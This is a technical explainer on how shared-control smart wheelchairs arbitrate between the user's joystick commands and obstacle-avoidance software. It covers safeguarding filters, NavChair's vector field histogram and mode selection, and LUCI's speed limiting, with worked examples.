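# Arbitration and command blending in shared-control smart wheelchairs

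## How a powered wheelchair can be driven by two parties

A powered wheelchair is an electrically driven chair that its occupant steers, usually with a joystick on the armrest. A smart wheelchair adds sensors and a computer that can influence where the chair goes. Some carry the occupant to a chosen destination with no further steering, and others do nothing until a collision is near. In shared control, the occupant and the software both affect the chair's motion during the same task. *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots* (Argall, 2015) places shared control on a continuum from manual driving to full automation.

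Laboratories have built such chairs since the early 1980s. NavChair, from the University of Michigan, is an early and well-documented example. Few have reached their intended users. In *Filling the Gap between Research and Market*, García, Marrón-Romera and colleagues (2023) found only one model still on the market, and its only function is to follow a line.

Two parties drive a shared-control wheelchair. The user sits in the chair and steers it. The autonomy is the chair's sensing and planning software, which proposes a motion or alters the one the user asked for.

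The intended users are people who cannot use an ordinary joystick safely or at all. Simpson, LoPresti and Cooper (2008), in *How many people would benefit from a smart wheelchair?*, list symptoms that interfere with driving across the diagnoses that lead to wheelchair use, including tremor in Parkinson disease, weakness in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, spasticity in cerebral palsy, impaired reasoning after brain injury, and low vision. They cite a survey of 65 clinicians in 29 US states, who put the share of clients who wanted a powered chair but could not safely drive one with any existing control at 10 to 40 percent. Clinicians surveyed for *Adequacy of power wheelchair control interfaces for persons with severe disabilities* said that 40 percent of the patients who receive training find steering and manoeuvring difficult or impossible. Both figures are clinicians' impressions, not patient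 counts.

These symptoms affect driving in different ways. A spasm distorts the control signal of someone who knows where to go. Someone with low vision may have a steady hand but not see a table leg. Cognitive impairment may affect the choice of route itself. Help that suits one of these people can be useless or a nuisance to another.

### From joystick to wheels

Each of the chair's two drive wheels has its own motor, and the chair steers by running them at different speeds. Gillham, Pepper and colleagues (2018), in *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics for adapting driving assistance*, give the relation between the wheel speeds and the motion of the chair:

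forward speed v = (v_right + v_left) / 2

turning rate ω = (v_right − v_left) / W

Here W is the distance between the drive wheels. If W is 0.5 m and the chair has to turn 30 degrees to the left in two seconds while holding 0.5 m/s, the turning rate is 0.26 radians per second, so the right wheel must run at about 0.57 m/s and the left at about 0.43 m/s. Neither equation has a term for sideways motion, so a chair that is 10 cm off the centre line of a doorway cannot slide across and has to turn, drive and turn back.

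The joystick supplies two numbers, one for forward and reverse and the other for turning. *Simulation System of Electric-Powered Wheelchairs for Training Purposes* gives 0 to 18 degrees as the typical range of stick tilt. Speed is proportional to the tilt, except in a dead zone where small movements have no effect. The chair's electronics then scale the signal using a selected profile. According to Gillham and colleagues, a chair usually stores up to five profiles, so the same push of the stick can produce slow movement indoors and faster movement on the pavement. The electronics also ramp acceleration to smooth the motion. A clinician or technician tunes these settings to the user, largely by trial and error. Some users with little hand movement need full speed at half deflection, and some find pulling easier than pushing and have forward and reverse swapped. The autonomous controller therefore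 can't interpret a raw joystick reading reliably without the chair's settings.

A joystick held 30 degrees to the left of forward commands a forward speed and a turning rate, so a chair that follows the command exactly drives in a circle. The user straightens the stick once the chair points the right way. NavChair's software instead treated the stick's angle as the direction in which the user wanted to travel. Obstacle-avoidance methods that compare directions need an interpretation of this kind.

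Many users have no proportional joystick and commonly drive with sip-and-puff controls, which respond to breath through a straw, or head arrays, which are switches in the headrest. *Agent-Based Intelligent Interface for Wheelchair Movement Control* classifies such controls as non-proportional, meaning that the user picks a direction and the speed is preset. Argall adds that these devices can generally issue commands in only one dimension at a time, so the user may be unable to drive and turn at once. The autonomy therefore receives a coarser signal from the users who need it most.

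A second party can enter this chain between the input device and the motor controller. *NavChair* (Simpson, Levine and colleagues, 1998) describes a computer that interrupts the connection between the joystick module and the power module and uses the user's input and a sonar map of the surroundings to decide what to send on. *The Smart Wheelchair Component System* (Simpson, LoPresti and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar system, built as an add-on for several makes of chair. Both the joystick and the chair's interface module plug into it. Ten times a second, its software reads the user's signal and all the sensors and sends out a signal that the motor controller treats as joystick input. Most of the time this signal is identical to the user's. When an obstacle is near, the software moves the speed or direction component towards neutral, or turns the chair away. Several of these rules can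 apply at once and leave the chair unable to move in any direction, so the add-on has a switch that restores the unmodified joystick signal.

Newer chairs do the same over a digital bus, the shared data line that links a chair's electronic modules. In *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a laptop sends velocity commands to a small circuit board, which turns them into two voltages, one for forward speed and one for rotation. An interface on the chair then converts the voltages into bus messages. Whatever the wiring, the computer has the user's two numbers and two of its own, and it must pass on one pair.

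### Sensing, goal inference and arbitration

A shared-control system does up to three jobs. It senses obstacles. It may also infer the goal by estimating where the user wants to go from the joystick input, the surroundings and past behaviour. Many systems represent this estimate as a belief, which is the probability that the autonomy assigns to each possible goal. Finally, the system applies an arbitration rule, which sets how much control the user and the autonomy each have at a given moment.

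Argall's notation makes the last job precise. The autonomy computes a command u from the state x, which holds the nearby obstacles, the possible goals and the chair's own position and speed. The user issues a command q. A function β turns the pair into the command that the motors execute:

û = β(u, q)

The function can return q untouched, or u, or a standstill. It can also return something in between, such as a weighted average, and this is command blending: arbitration that combines the two commands into one motor command, where other schemes choose between them. (Argall uses "blend" for both, and usage varies across the literature.)

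Under safeguarding, the user steers and the autonomy intervenes only to prevent a predicted collision or fall. The design targets of the Smart Wheelchair Component System suggest that even this requires a guess about the user's goal. The chair was meant to keep an average clearance of 30 cm from obstacles, but also to pull up within 15 cm of a table and pass through a door 81 cm wide. Its builders acknowledged that some of these targets exclude one another. A chair 63.5 cm wide, as NavChair was, has less than 9 cm to spare on each side of an 81 cm door. The acceptable distance from a table depends on whether the user is passing it or sitting down at it, and the sensor readings of the table don't show which.

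One remedy is to give the chair several assistance modes, such as door passage or wall following, each with its own split of control. Choosing the right mode still depends on knowing what the user is trying to do.

### Destination, path and motor command

Control can also be divided by level. Argall describes a high level, which covers choosing a goal and planning a route, and a low level, which covers motion commands and obstacle avoidance. Splitting the high level in two is useful because in some chairs one party chooses the goal and the other plans the route.

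*Recent trends in assistive technology for mobility* (Cowan, Fregly and colleagues, 2012) describes a chair from Imperial College London, seen on a tour of European laboratories, that divides control at the destination. The user selects a destination through a brain-computer interface, which reads commands from the brain's electrical activity, and the chair drives there along a recorded path. Such interfaces carry too little information per second for steering, but enough to pick from a list. A faster signal triggers emergency stops.

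The same group's collaborative wheelchair assistant steers along a recorded path while the user controls the speed. A helper first records the path by walking the chair along it. The user then starts and stops the chair, and can push it off the path to avoid an obstacle. During such a detour the chair behaves like a mass on a damped spring, and it returns to the path once the user lets go. Users don't need navigation skills, but they must be able to see when to stop, and someone has to record a new path for every new place.

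When control is shared at the level of the motor command, the user makes all the choices from moment to moment and the software adjusts the resulting command. The Component System works at this level, as do most schemes that take both the user's joystick input and a command proposed by the software.

Some chairs span more than one level. Users of the CoNav Chair choose a destination on a map and can use the joystick at any time to adjust the route the software plans. Xu and colleagues had 21 adults drive the chair down an obstructed corridor. Joystick use averaged 14 percent in shared control and 61 percent in manual driving. Every participant drove manually first and with shared control last, so practice may explain part of the difference. None of them had the impairments the chair is meant for.

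The level at which control is divided determines how much the software must infer about the user's goal. If the user names a destination, the goal is known, but the chair can only go to places for which it has a map or markers. Simpson, LoPresti and Cooper note that chairs of this sort usually cannot cope with unplanned obstacles. A user who keeps control of the joystick can go anywhere and change their mind on the way, but the software must then infer where they are heading from only the joystick input and the surroundings.

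### Three test cases

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A chair drives at 0.5 m/s towards a wall 2 m away. An open door 0.9 m wide is straight ahead, and a desk is 30 degrees to the left. Distances and angles are measured from the middle of the chair's front edge, and the joystick's angle is taken as the direction the user is asking to travel.

From 2 m away, the left post of a 0.9 m door is about 13 degrees left of the centre line (the angle whose tangent is 0.45/2). A chair as wide as NavChair has 13 cm to spare on each side, so if it drives straight from there, it clears both posts only if its heading is within about 4 degrees of the centre line. If it drives straight at 30 degrees to the left, it reaches the wall 1.15 m left of the door's centre, well past the post.

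Time is also short. Simpson, LoPresti and colleagues found in informal tests that one powered chair took about 27 cm to stop from 0.4 m/s. At the same deceleration, stopping from 0.5 m/s takes about 42 cm, so the chair has a little over three seconds before it must start braking for the wall. At ten updates a second, the command can be revised about thirty times in that period.

| Case | Stick | What the user wants | What the autonomy proposes |
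|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-goal | 30° left | To reach the desk | Drive straight ahead, through the door |
| Slipped-hand | 30° left | To go through the door; a spasm moved the stick | Drive straight ahead, through the door |
| Wanted-contact | Straight ahead | To push a half-closed door open with the footplates | Stop before touching the door |

The chair should follow the stick in the wrong-goal case and ignore it in the slipped-hand case. But the stick reads 30 degrees left in both, and the room, the speed and the autonomy's proposal are also the same. Since β is a function, any rule that uses only these data does the same thing in both cases. Always following the stick takes the first person to the desk but sends the second towards a wall. Always following the autonomy's proposal gets the second person through the door but takes the first somewhere they were steering away from. Stopping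 is safe in both cases, but neither person gets where they want to go.

The autonomy cannot observe the physical action that the user intends, only the action that the interface measures. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, represent the two with separate variables. To learn how they differ for a particular person, they showed each participant a command such as "Soft Puff" on a screen and recorded what the sip-and-puff device received. During driving, the software combines that personal error model with a prediction of what the user would want to do next. If it infers with enough certainty that the measured action was a mistake, it blocks the command or substitutes the inferred one; otherwise the command goes through unchanged.

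Ten people tried the system on a simulated point robot, and both forms of help reduced completion time and workload. However, they were steering along predefined paths, which gave the software a good basis for predicting their actions. It would have a much weaker basis in a room with both a desk and a door. More data could help distinguish a user who wants the desk from one whose hand has slipped, such as a record of how often this user's hand slips or where they tend to go at this hour. Waiting can also help, because a spasm may pass within a second, while a person who wants the desk will keep pointing at it. But each second of waiting uses up half a metre of the two metres available.

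When the user wants contact, the failure occurs at a different stage. Suppose a door that opens away from the chair stands at 45 degrees, covering about 64 cm of the opening and leaving 26 cm, too little for the chair. The sensors detect the door correctly, and the autonomy may even put all its belief on the right goal, beyond the doorway. But a rule that prevents forward movement whenever something is close ahead, like one in the Component System, stops the chair short of a door the user could have pushed open.

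## Vetoing, slowing and deflecting the user's command

A safeguarding system that predicts a collision or a fall can stop the chair, reduce its speed or change its direction. One formula covers all three:

û = the command in both C(q) and S(x) that lies closest to q

As before, q is the user's command and x is the current state. S(x) is the set of safe commands. A command is safe if the chair, after following it until the next update, can still brake to a halt before it touches anything. For a chair moving at speed v towards an obstacle at distance d along its path, that means

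v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d − m

where t is the delay before the brakes act, a is the deceleration and m is a safety margin. C(q) is the set of commands from which the autonomy may choose, and only this set differs between the three forms. A system that can only stop the chair chooses between q and a standstill. One that slows the chair may multiply q by any factor from 0 to 1, and one that deflects may choose any command the chair can carry out. If q is already safe, the closest safe command is q itself and the user notices nothing. Engineers call a rule of this kind a minimal-intervention filter.

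"Closest" depends on how the designer measures distance. One way is to treat commands as arrows in the plane of the joystick. If the user pushes the stick fully forward at an obstacle and the nearest free direction is 30 degrees to the left, the closest safe command is an 87 percent push in that direction. This is half the stick's travel from q, while a standstill is the full travel away. Taken literally, the formula therefore steers the chair around obstacles and stops it only when there is no free direction within 90 degrees of the user's command. A designer who wants the chair to stop when the user aims straight at something has to restrict C(q) or measure distance differently.

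### Stopping and slowing

Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, describe a platform for wheelchairs that a remote helper can drive. An onboard safety layer may halt the chair, apply the brake and alert the helper, but it may never start, resume or steer motion. It overrides both the user's joystick and the helper when an obstacle is less than 50 cm away in the direction of travel. Chandra and colleagues have measured their sensors on a small-scale vehicle but have not yet tested most of the specified safety behaviour.

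A fixed distance is simple, but it suits only one range of speeds. The chair that needed 27 cm to stop from 0.4 m/s decelerates at about 0.3 m/s², so 50 cm is enough only below about 0.55 m/s, ignoring any delay. The laser scanner in AVD takes about 90 milliseconds to deliver a scan, and a chair at that speed travels another 5 cm in that time.

Scaling the speed avoids an abrupt cutoff, and LUCI, a commercial add-on for powered chairs, takes this approach. Loke, Goh and colleagues explain in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* that LUCI divides the joystick's directions into eight zones and sorts its sensor data into the same zones. (One of the paper's authors works for LUCI's maker.) Ten times a second, it sets two limits for each zone, one on forward or reverse speed and one on turning. It reduces any command above a limit to that limit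 and leaves gentler commands unchanged. LUCI's developer documentation, in *msgs package*, instead describes these values as percentages that scale the joystick signal, in which case even a gentle push would produce less movement.

When a wheelchair limits forward speed and turning separately, slowing it can also change its path. Suppose the user pushes the stick forward and left, at 70 percent on each axis, and the limits are 20 percent forward and 70 percent turning. The chair receives a command of 20 percent forward and 70 percent left, so it turns much more sharply than the user asked.

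The *LUCI Safety Report* (2021), printed in the trade magazine Mobility Management, gives the maker's own test results. Testers drove each chair model at targets more than 275 times. When the sensors had detected a stationary object, LUCI always slowed the chair before any contact, and in about 95 percent of attempts it stopped the chair before contact. If the tester then kept using the joystick to try to hit the obstacle, the chair stayed clear in about 90 percent of cases. The report gives the chair manufacturers' braking distances from full speed as 6.6 to 9.2 feet (2.0 to 2.8 m), so a system for fast chairs must start slowing them well before they are 50 cm from an obstacle.

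The formula allows a filter to do nothing until the last safe moment and then brake hard. Control barrier functions are a way to start earlier. The designer picks a function b(x) that is positive when the chair is safe and falls to zero at the boundary, and the filter finds the command closest to the user's that satisfies

db/dt ≥ −γ·b

so b may fall quickly while it is large but only slowly near zero. For a chair driving at a wall with a 15 cm margin, b can be d − 0.15, which shrinks at the speed of the chair. The condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − 0.15). With γ = 0.5 per second, a chair at 0.5 m/s keeps its speed until it is 1.15 m from the wall and then slows gradually, never harder than 0.25 m/s². A last-moment filter would leave it alone until 0.57 m and then brake at the full 0.3 m/s². Earlier slowing is smoother, but the user loses speed over more than half a metre in which the later brake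 would not have interfered.

*Safety with Agency* (2025) reports that drivers in a motorsport setting preferred a smoother safety filter to a conventional one, and that it improved their comfort, satisfaction and sense of agency. The filter learns from trial interactions how close an action comes to disaster, so it needs no equations for the vehicle. It is an open question whether the same benefits hold for wheelchair users moving indoors at walking pace.

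### Deflecting with the Minimum Vector Field Histogram

NavChair's main method of deflection is derived from the Vector Field Histogram, which was developed for round robots and moved them through clutter with little loss of speed. On a wheelchair, it made abrupt turns that would feel jerky to a seated person, and it could not steer the rectangular chair safely through doors. Simpson and colleagues describe its replacement, the Minimum Vector Field Histogram (MVFH), in four steps.

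1. The software keeps a map of small squares centred on the chair, the certainty grid. Each time a sonar reading places an object in a square, the count for that square goes up, so a stray echo adds little and a table leg soon stands out. Wheel sensors keep the map aligned as the chair moves.
2. The software converts the grid into a polar histogram h, which gives an obstacle density for each direction of travel. The density combines how certain an object is with how near it is.
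3. It adds a parabola w whose lowest point is at the joystick's direction j. The chair travels in the direction where the sum s of h and w is smallest.
4. It sets the speed according to how close obstacles come to the projected path. This step uses the chair's true rectangular outline, which allows the chair to approach objects closely.

The third step decides how much say the user has over direction. Write the parabola as k(θ − j)², where θ is a possible direction of travel and k sets how steep the sides are:

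s(θ) = h(θ) + k(θ − j)²

The chosen direction has the lowest sum, so its sum can't exceed h(j), the sum at j. The chair therefore can't turn more than √(h(j)/k) away from the joystick's direction. If the obstacle density in that direction is 100, the limit is 50 degrees with k = 0.04, which gives a wide parabola, and 20 degrees with k = 0.25. The limit also shrinks as the obstacle density falls, and when h(j) is zero the chair goes exactly where the stick points.

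MVFH doesn't follow the minimal-intervention formula exactly. It weighs closeness to the user's command against obstacle density, so it may turn the chair slightly away from a wall the chair would have cleared anyway. The hard protection against collisions comes from the speed set in the fourth step.

### Other ways to deflect

NavChair also used a repulsive-force method, the Vector Force Field. Each object on the map repels the chair with a force that depends on its distance. Because the chair is not round, the software computes the force at five points on it and uses the sum to change the direction of travel. In a later chair, described in *OpenNav* (2024), targets attract it, repulsion from obstacles sets the turning rate, and the distance to the nearest obstacle sets the forward speed.

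Repulsive forces take little computation, but adding them together discards information. In front of a doorway, the sideways pushes from the two posts cancel while their backward pushes add up, so the total force points away from an opening that the chair could fit through. A histogram would still show the gap. Leblebicioğlu, Özgül and Padır (2026), in *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments*, found that a force-guided autonomous chair behaved differently around obstacles when it was modelled as an ellipse rather than a point.

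With MVFH and the repulsive forces both running, one able-bodied driver took 9.35 seconds to steer NavChair through a slalom, compared with 7.09 seconds without assistance. The smallest clearance grew from 53 to 59 cm.

Dynamic-window methods, another technique from mobile robotics, search over pairs of forward speed and turning rate instead of directions. They consider only the pairs that the motors can reach before the next update. At 0.5 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 0.3 m/s² and ten updates a second, the reachable forward speeds are 0.47 to 0.53 m/s. Each pair traces an arc, and the method discards any arc on which the chair could not stop before the first obstacle. A robot then scores the remaining pairs by progress towards its goal. A safeguarded wheelchair can instead score them by closeness to the user's command, which gives the general formula with a restricted C(q). Arcs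 suit a chair that cannot slide sideways, but the method needs an accurate braking rate, which varies with the chair, its load and the slope.

Loke and colleagues added deflection to LUCI with an algorithm called REACT. It intervenes only if the user's command exceeds the speed limit for its zone and that limit, averaged over the last ten readings, has fallen below a threshold. The threshold rises with speed. REACT then scores 21 headings, spread over a 120-degree cone around the stick's direction, by the speed limit at each heading and how close it is to the user's heading. It sends the best heading at the user's speed or the limit, whichever is lower.

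The weights determine how readily the method turns the chair away from the user's command. Each unit of the limit L, which runs from 0 to 100, adds 1.25 points to a heading's score, and each radian between the heading and the stick direction subtracts 50. A heading 30 degrees from the stick direction is therefore chosen over it if its limit is more than about 21 units higher. Loke and colleagues acknowledge that these settings favour safety over similarity to the command and can redirect the chair aggressively.

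### The three test cases

In the wrong-goal case, a system that only stops or slows the chair does not use the autonomy's prediction that the goal is the door, so the chair drives to the desk and slows down as it arrives. LUCI, which ignores obstacles above the chair's power base so that users can pull in under tables, would let this user pull in under the desk. In the slipped-hand case, the chair follows the same stick reading towards the desk or the wall and avoids a collision, but takes the user to the wrong place.

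Deflection can steer the chair towards the wrong goal even when the system does no goal inference. Suppose MVFH measures a density of 100 everywhere except within 4 degrees of the door's centre line, where the chair clears both posts and the density is zero. The nearest free heading is then 26 degrees from the stick direction. The wide parabola gives that heading a penalty of 0.04 × 26² ≈ 27, less than the 100 for carrying on towards the desk, so the chair turns towards the door. The narrow parabola gives it a penalty of 169, so the chair follows the stick. The turn under the wide setting helps a user whose hand slipped but frustrates one who wants to reach the desk.

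Two openings cause a similar problem. If the stick points at a pillar with an equal gap 25 degrees to each side, the wide parabola gives both gaps the same score, and sensor noise determines which way the chair goes. Moving the stick 2 degrees to the left breaks the tie, because the left gap's penalty is then 21 points and the right gap's is 29. The same tie can occur in REACT, which averages its readings only when deciding whether to intervene, not when scoring headings, so its choice could flip from one update to the next. *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) describes a module that lets the user choose by aiming. It stops the chair about 15 cm from an obstacle approached head-on and steers around one approached at an angle.

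All three forms fail when the user wants contact, because S(x) contains no command that would make the chair touch the half-closed door. A scaling system still stops the chair, only more gradually than a stop-only system, and a deflecting system may turn it away from the door altogether. Allowing contact at very low speed would solve this, but the sensors would then have to distinguish a door from a person's shins.

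### Whether the user stays in charge

*VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) calls safeguard modes intrusive because they override or interrupt the person's command, although designers often present safeguarding as the arrangement that leaves the user in charge. Three kinds of failure support this criticism.

Stalls are the most obvious problem. With its parabola narrowed for doors, NavChair got an able-bodied driver through an 81 cm opening in 70 percent of attempts, although without assistance the chair could pass through openings as narrow as its own width. The failures typically came from approaching at an angle, after which the driver had to back up and try again. Backing up is a nuisance with a joystick and much worse with sip-and-puff controls. Loke and colleagues left out almost all the reversing tasks for their sip-and-puff driver. After feedback from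 users, LUCI's maker instead chose to let the chair pass so close to things at its sides that the armrest sometimes scrapes them, according to Mobility Management.

False readings stop or slow the chair when nothing is in front of it. The maker's testers measured a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent while driving at about 3.5 mph (1.6 m/s) in a mock home and nearby streets. They counted only alarms that would make an experienced user override the system. If that is the rate per manoeuvre, someone who makes 50 manoeuvres a day would get about two of these alarms a day.

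Slowing is harder for the user to interpret than a stop. LUCI checks the ground about 2.5 m ahead and drops to walking speed if its sensors can't detect it, so the chair may slow on a shiny floor that looks clear to the user. Redirection can be worse. One of Loke and colleagues' participants, a 29-year-old man with cerebral palsy and impaired vision, gave REACT his highest rating for confidence but his lowest for how often he would do the tasks. They suspect that the unexpected changes of heading disoriented him, and he later preferred a milder setting. He had 7 safety incidents with REACT and 4 with LUCI alone, while the sip-and-puff driver had 3 with REACT and 9 with LUCI alone. These are single cases, but they suggest that deflection suits some drivers and that others are better off with a chair that only slows.

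LUCI has a button that lets the user override its interventions. Its maker writes that with this button "the user always wins in a disagreement with LUCI", and lists pushing things open with the footplate among the reasons to press it. The button suspends collision avoidance for 20 seconds, during which a chair moving at 0.5 m/s travels 10 m. It also suspends drop-off protection, so a user who presses it to push open a door at the top of a step has no protection from the step.

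Users who can't reach the override button need another switch for it. Loke and colleagues let participants choose between turning REACT on and off by hand and a button that suspends it for 30 seconds. An override also relies on the user to judge the danger correctly. If the system was fitted because of the user's low vision or impaired judgement, the override depends on the same ability that the clinician doubted.

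## Choosing the assistance mode automatically

No single setting of NavChair's obstacle avoidance worked everywhere. In a crowded room, the chair should keep well clear of table legs and people, so it needs the freedom to turn away from the joystick's direction. At a doorway, it has to drive between two posts with a few centimetres to spare on each side, and a chair that turns away from obstacles won't go in. *NavChair: An Example of a Shared-Control System for Assistive Technologies* (Levine, Bell and Koren, 1994) illustrates the conflict with a chair approaching a doorway. The chair can pass through the doorway or steer around it, but the two behaviours can't run at the same time. NavChair therefore has several assistance modes, and either the user or the software has to choose among them.

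### What each mode controls

NavChair's default mode is general obstacle avoidance. It uses both of the chair's deflection methods, applying the histogram method with a wide parabola and adding the repulsive forces. The chair has more control over direction in this mode than in the others.

Door passage mode mostly reduces how much the chair interferes with the user's steering. It switches off the repulsive forces and narrows the parabola, so the chair stays close to the direction the user chose. The two doorposts still push the chair towards the middle of the opening, and it slows as it approaches. The user therefore only has to point the joystick roughly at the door for the chair to go through the centre. The chair does not steer itself into the doorway if the user points somewhere else.

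In wall following, the chair uses the sonars facing the wall to stay parallel to it, instead of either deflection method. The sonars at the front and on the other side detect obstacles, and the chair slows as the nearest one gets closer. The user only has to hold the stick roughly along the wall. Once the stick points far enough away from the wall, the chair leaves the mode and follows the stick. In an empty hallway with one able-bodied driver, the chair's minimum clearance averaged 41 cm in this mode and 56 cm in general avoidance.

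Simpson and colleagues tested whether a separate door mode was worth having. One able-bodied driver steered NavChair toward a door of varying width, making ten attempts at each width in general avoidance mode and ten in door passage mode. Door passage mode got the chair through much narrower openings, succeeding in 70 percent of its ten attempts at 81 cm (32 inches). The team singled out that width because US federal accessibility rules from 1984 set it as the minimum doorway width.

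Seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 90 percent. Levine and colleagues put the standard door width at 76 cm, so many doors are also narrower than 81 cm. The larger limitation is that the driver needed no help, so the experiment measured how much each mode got in the way of such a driver. We can't tell from it how often a person with a tremor would get through, with or without the door mode.

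### From sonar and map to a mode

The simplest method is to have the user choose the mode. Levine and colleagues objected that this undermines the chair's main benefit for people who cannot operate an additional input. Adding voice commands for mode selection would also require more training. NavChair's builders limited its voice control to nine commands, all for motion, because each extra command lengthened the training of both the recogniser and the user.

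Simpson and colleagues had the software choose, using two kinds of evidence. The sonars indicate whether there is a door ahead or a wall alongside. A topological map, which lists places and how they connect without drawing them to scale, indicates what people usually do at the chair's present location. A Bayesian network combines the two. Such a network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, and it lets software reason back from what it observes to the likely cause. The rule underneath is Bayes' theorem:

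Pr(mode | evidence) = Pr(evidence | mode) × Pr(mode) / Pr(evidence)

NavChair's computer ran at 33 MHz, so the team reduced the network to a short series of equations. Each decision takes six steps.

1. The software estimates how probable the latest sonar readings would be if there were a door ahead, and how probable if there were none. It does the same for a wall at the side.
2. It looks up the chair's location on the map.
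3. A table gives the probability, at that location, that each mode is the right one. This is the prior, the probability before any sonar evidence.
4. Two more tables give the probability that the sonars would find a door, or a wall, at that location if a given mode were the right one. With these, the software converts the estimates from step 1 into the probability of the readings under each mode.
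5. It multiplies each mode's prior by its door figure and its wall figure, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
6. It selects the mode with the highest result.

Take the chair from the test cases, 2 m from the door, and only two modes. The numbers are invented. The map gives door passage a prior of 0.3 in this room and general avoidance 0.7. The sonar readings have a probability of 0.9 if a door is ahead and 0.1 if not. According to the tables, the sonars find a door here with probability 0.875 when door passage is the right mode and 0.125 when avoidance is. The readings then have a probability of 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8 under door passage, and 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2 under avoidance. If the wall evidence fits both modes equally well, it cancels out:

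door passage: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

general avoidance: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

Pr(door passage | evidence) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63

The chair switches to door passage. With the same sonar readings in other places, the map can reverse the decision:

| Place on the map | Prior for door passage | After the sonar readings | Mode selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a recess that looks like a door | 0.05 | 0.17 | General avoidance |
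| The room in the example | 0.30 | 0.63 | Door passage |
| Outside the bathroom | 0.80 | 0.94 | Door passage |

With even priors, a chair without the map would calculate a 0.8 probability of door passage in all three places and would try to drive into the recess.

Simpson and colleagues report that, in two experiments, the combined method chose modes better than sonar evidence alone and "compared favorably" with a human expert making the same decisions. They give no figures for either comparison and don't explain how the experimenters decided which mode was correct. A judge who looked only at the room could have missed what the driver wanted.

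The method depends heavily on probability tables that people filled in beforehand for a particular building and set of tasks. The chair could not work out the values itself. A map with 20 locations and three modes needs 60 priors, 60 door probabilities and 60 wall probabilities, and someone has to fill in the tables again for another building.

Another weakness is that the software treats the chair's location as certain. If the chair is outside the bathroom but the software places it in the corridor, the probability of door passage comes out at 0.17 instead of 0.94. Step 5 also multiplies the door evidence by the wall evidence as though the two were independent, but both come from the same twelve sonars, and the edge of a doorway can look like the end of a wall.

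Sonar noise could also switch the mode back and forth several times in a few seconds when the two products are nearly equal. Both would have been 0.21, for instance, if the readings in the example had been slightly less door-like, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Each switch would change the width of the parabola and turn the repulsive forces on or off, and a user who missed the change would misread the chair's next movement. NavChair's software limits how often the mode may change, but this also delays corrections. If changes had to be at least two seconds apart, a chair moving at 0.5 m/s would travel a metre in the wrong mode, which is half the distance to the wall.

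### A door the user does not want

Levine and colleagues recognised that a door in view does not show that the user wants to go through it. The network has no joystick input. It gives door passage the same probability, 0.63, in the wrong-goal case, where the user is steering towards the desk, and in the slipped-hand case.

Choosing the wrong mode does less damage than it might seem, because a NavChair mode sets how far the chair may deviate from the joystick direction, not its destination. With the illustrative settings from the deflection discussion, the narrow parabola in door passage mode lets the chair continue towards the desk. For the same reason, this mode does not help the person whose hand slipped. General avoidance would have turned that person towards the door, although the repulsive forces from the doorposts might then have kept the chair out.

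The wrong mode does harm when the user wants something close to the door. Suppose a light switch is on the wall just outside the left post, and the user points the stick 15 degrees left to reach it. With the same settings, the nearest free heading is 11 degrees from the stick and carries a penalty of 0.25 × 11² ≈ 30, far below the 100 for driving at the wall, so the chair turns into the doorway. From 2 m away, it does this for every stick direction between 4 and 24 degrees to the left. To avoid this, the user would have to aim well to the left of the switch.

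Choosing the most probable mode also ignores how bad each mistake would be. If the probability of door passage is 0.63, choosing it is better only if entering it wrongly is less than about 1.7 times as bad as wrongly staying out of it. The relative harm of these two mistakes would differ between a user who finds backing up easy and one who drives with sip-and-puff controls.

The network also cannot indicate that none of its modes fits. In the wanted-contact case, neither general avoidance nor door passage permits the touch that the user intends, yet the rescaling in step 5 makes the probabilities of the available modes add up to 1 whatever the sonar readings are. If the readings were very improbable under both modes, say 0.02 and 0.005, door passage would still have a probability of 0.63. The same problem arises when the user reaches the desk, because the chair stops short of it without a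 close-approach mode. Levine and colleagues list such a mode among NavChair's modes, but Simpson and colleagues, writing four years later, describe it as still to be added.

### Identifying the mode from steering

The example of a desk also led the NavChair group to look for evidence in the user's behaviour. Bell, Levine and colleagues point out in *An Identification Technique for Adaptive Shared Control in Human-Machine Systems* that a chair approaching a desk should dock if the user wants to sit at it and steer around it if the user wants to get past. The surroundings are the same in both cases, so the chair has to tell them apart by what the user does.

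No sensor measures the path a user intends to take. Bell and colleagues worked around this by having the software push the chair off course by a known amount and measure how the user corrected with the joystick. The correction depends on what the user is trying to do. A person driving down a narrow corridor is likely to correct small errors quickly, while someone crossing an open room may let them go.

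The software summarises these corrections in an autoregressive model, which predicts the present joystick position from recent joystick positions and recent disturbances:

J₀ = Σ aᵢJᵢ + Σ bᵢDᵢ

Here J is the joystick position, D is the applied disturbance, and i counts samples back in time, one every 30 milliseconds. The weights aᵢ and bᵢ describe how this user reacts, and the software fits them to recorded driving by least squares. It then uses the fitted model to predict the joystick position at each moment. When the smoothed prediction error passes a threshold, the software treats this as a change in the user's behaviour.

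In 1993 the team tested this in an on-screen simulation of a wheelchair that moved like NavChair. Two people drove as fast as they could through a series of empty hallways and single-obstacle rooms, with a time penalty for hitting a wall. The software identified rooms from steering alone 80 percent of the time for one driver and 86 percent for the other, and hallways 94 and 92 percent of the time. It mistook a hallway for a room only while the driver was entering or leaving a room. The drivers seemed to change their steering just before they reached a room. Bell and colleagues thought data processing might have caused the lag in recognizing the hallway when drivers left a room.

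Levine and colleagues later reported the same range of accuracy, 80 to 94 percent, for telling a room from a hallway by a single response, and nearly 100 percent as data accumulated. They describe the two subjects as operating NavChair, but the identical range suggests that these are the simulator results. The original stimulus was a brief shift in the joystick's resting position. Stronger and more varied disturbances improve the model but make the ride worse. In tests with five people, the team found that the chair's ordinary obstacle avoidance disturbed the driver's course enough that no artificial disturbance was needed.

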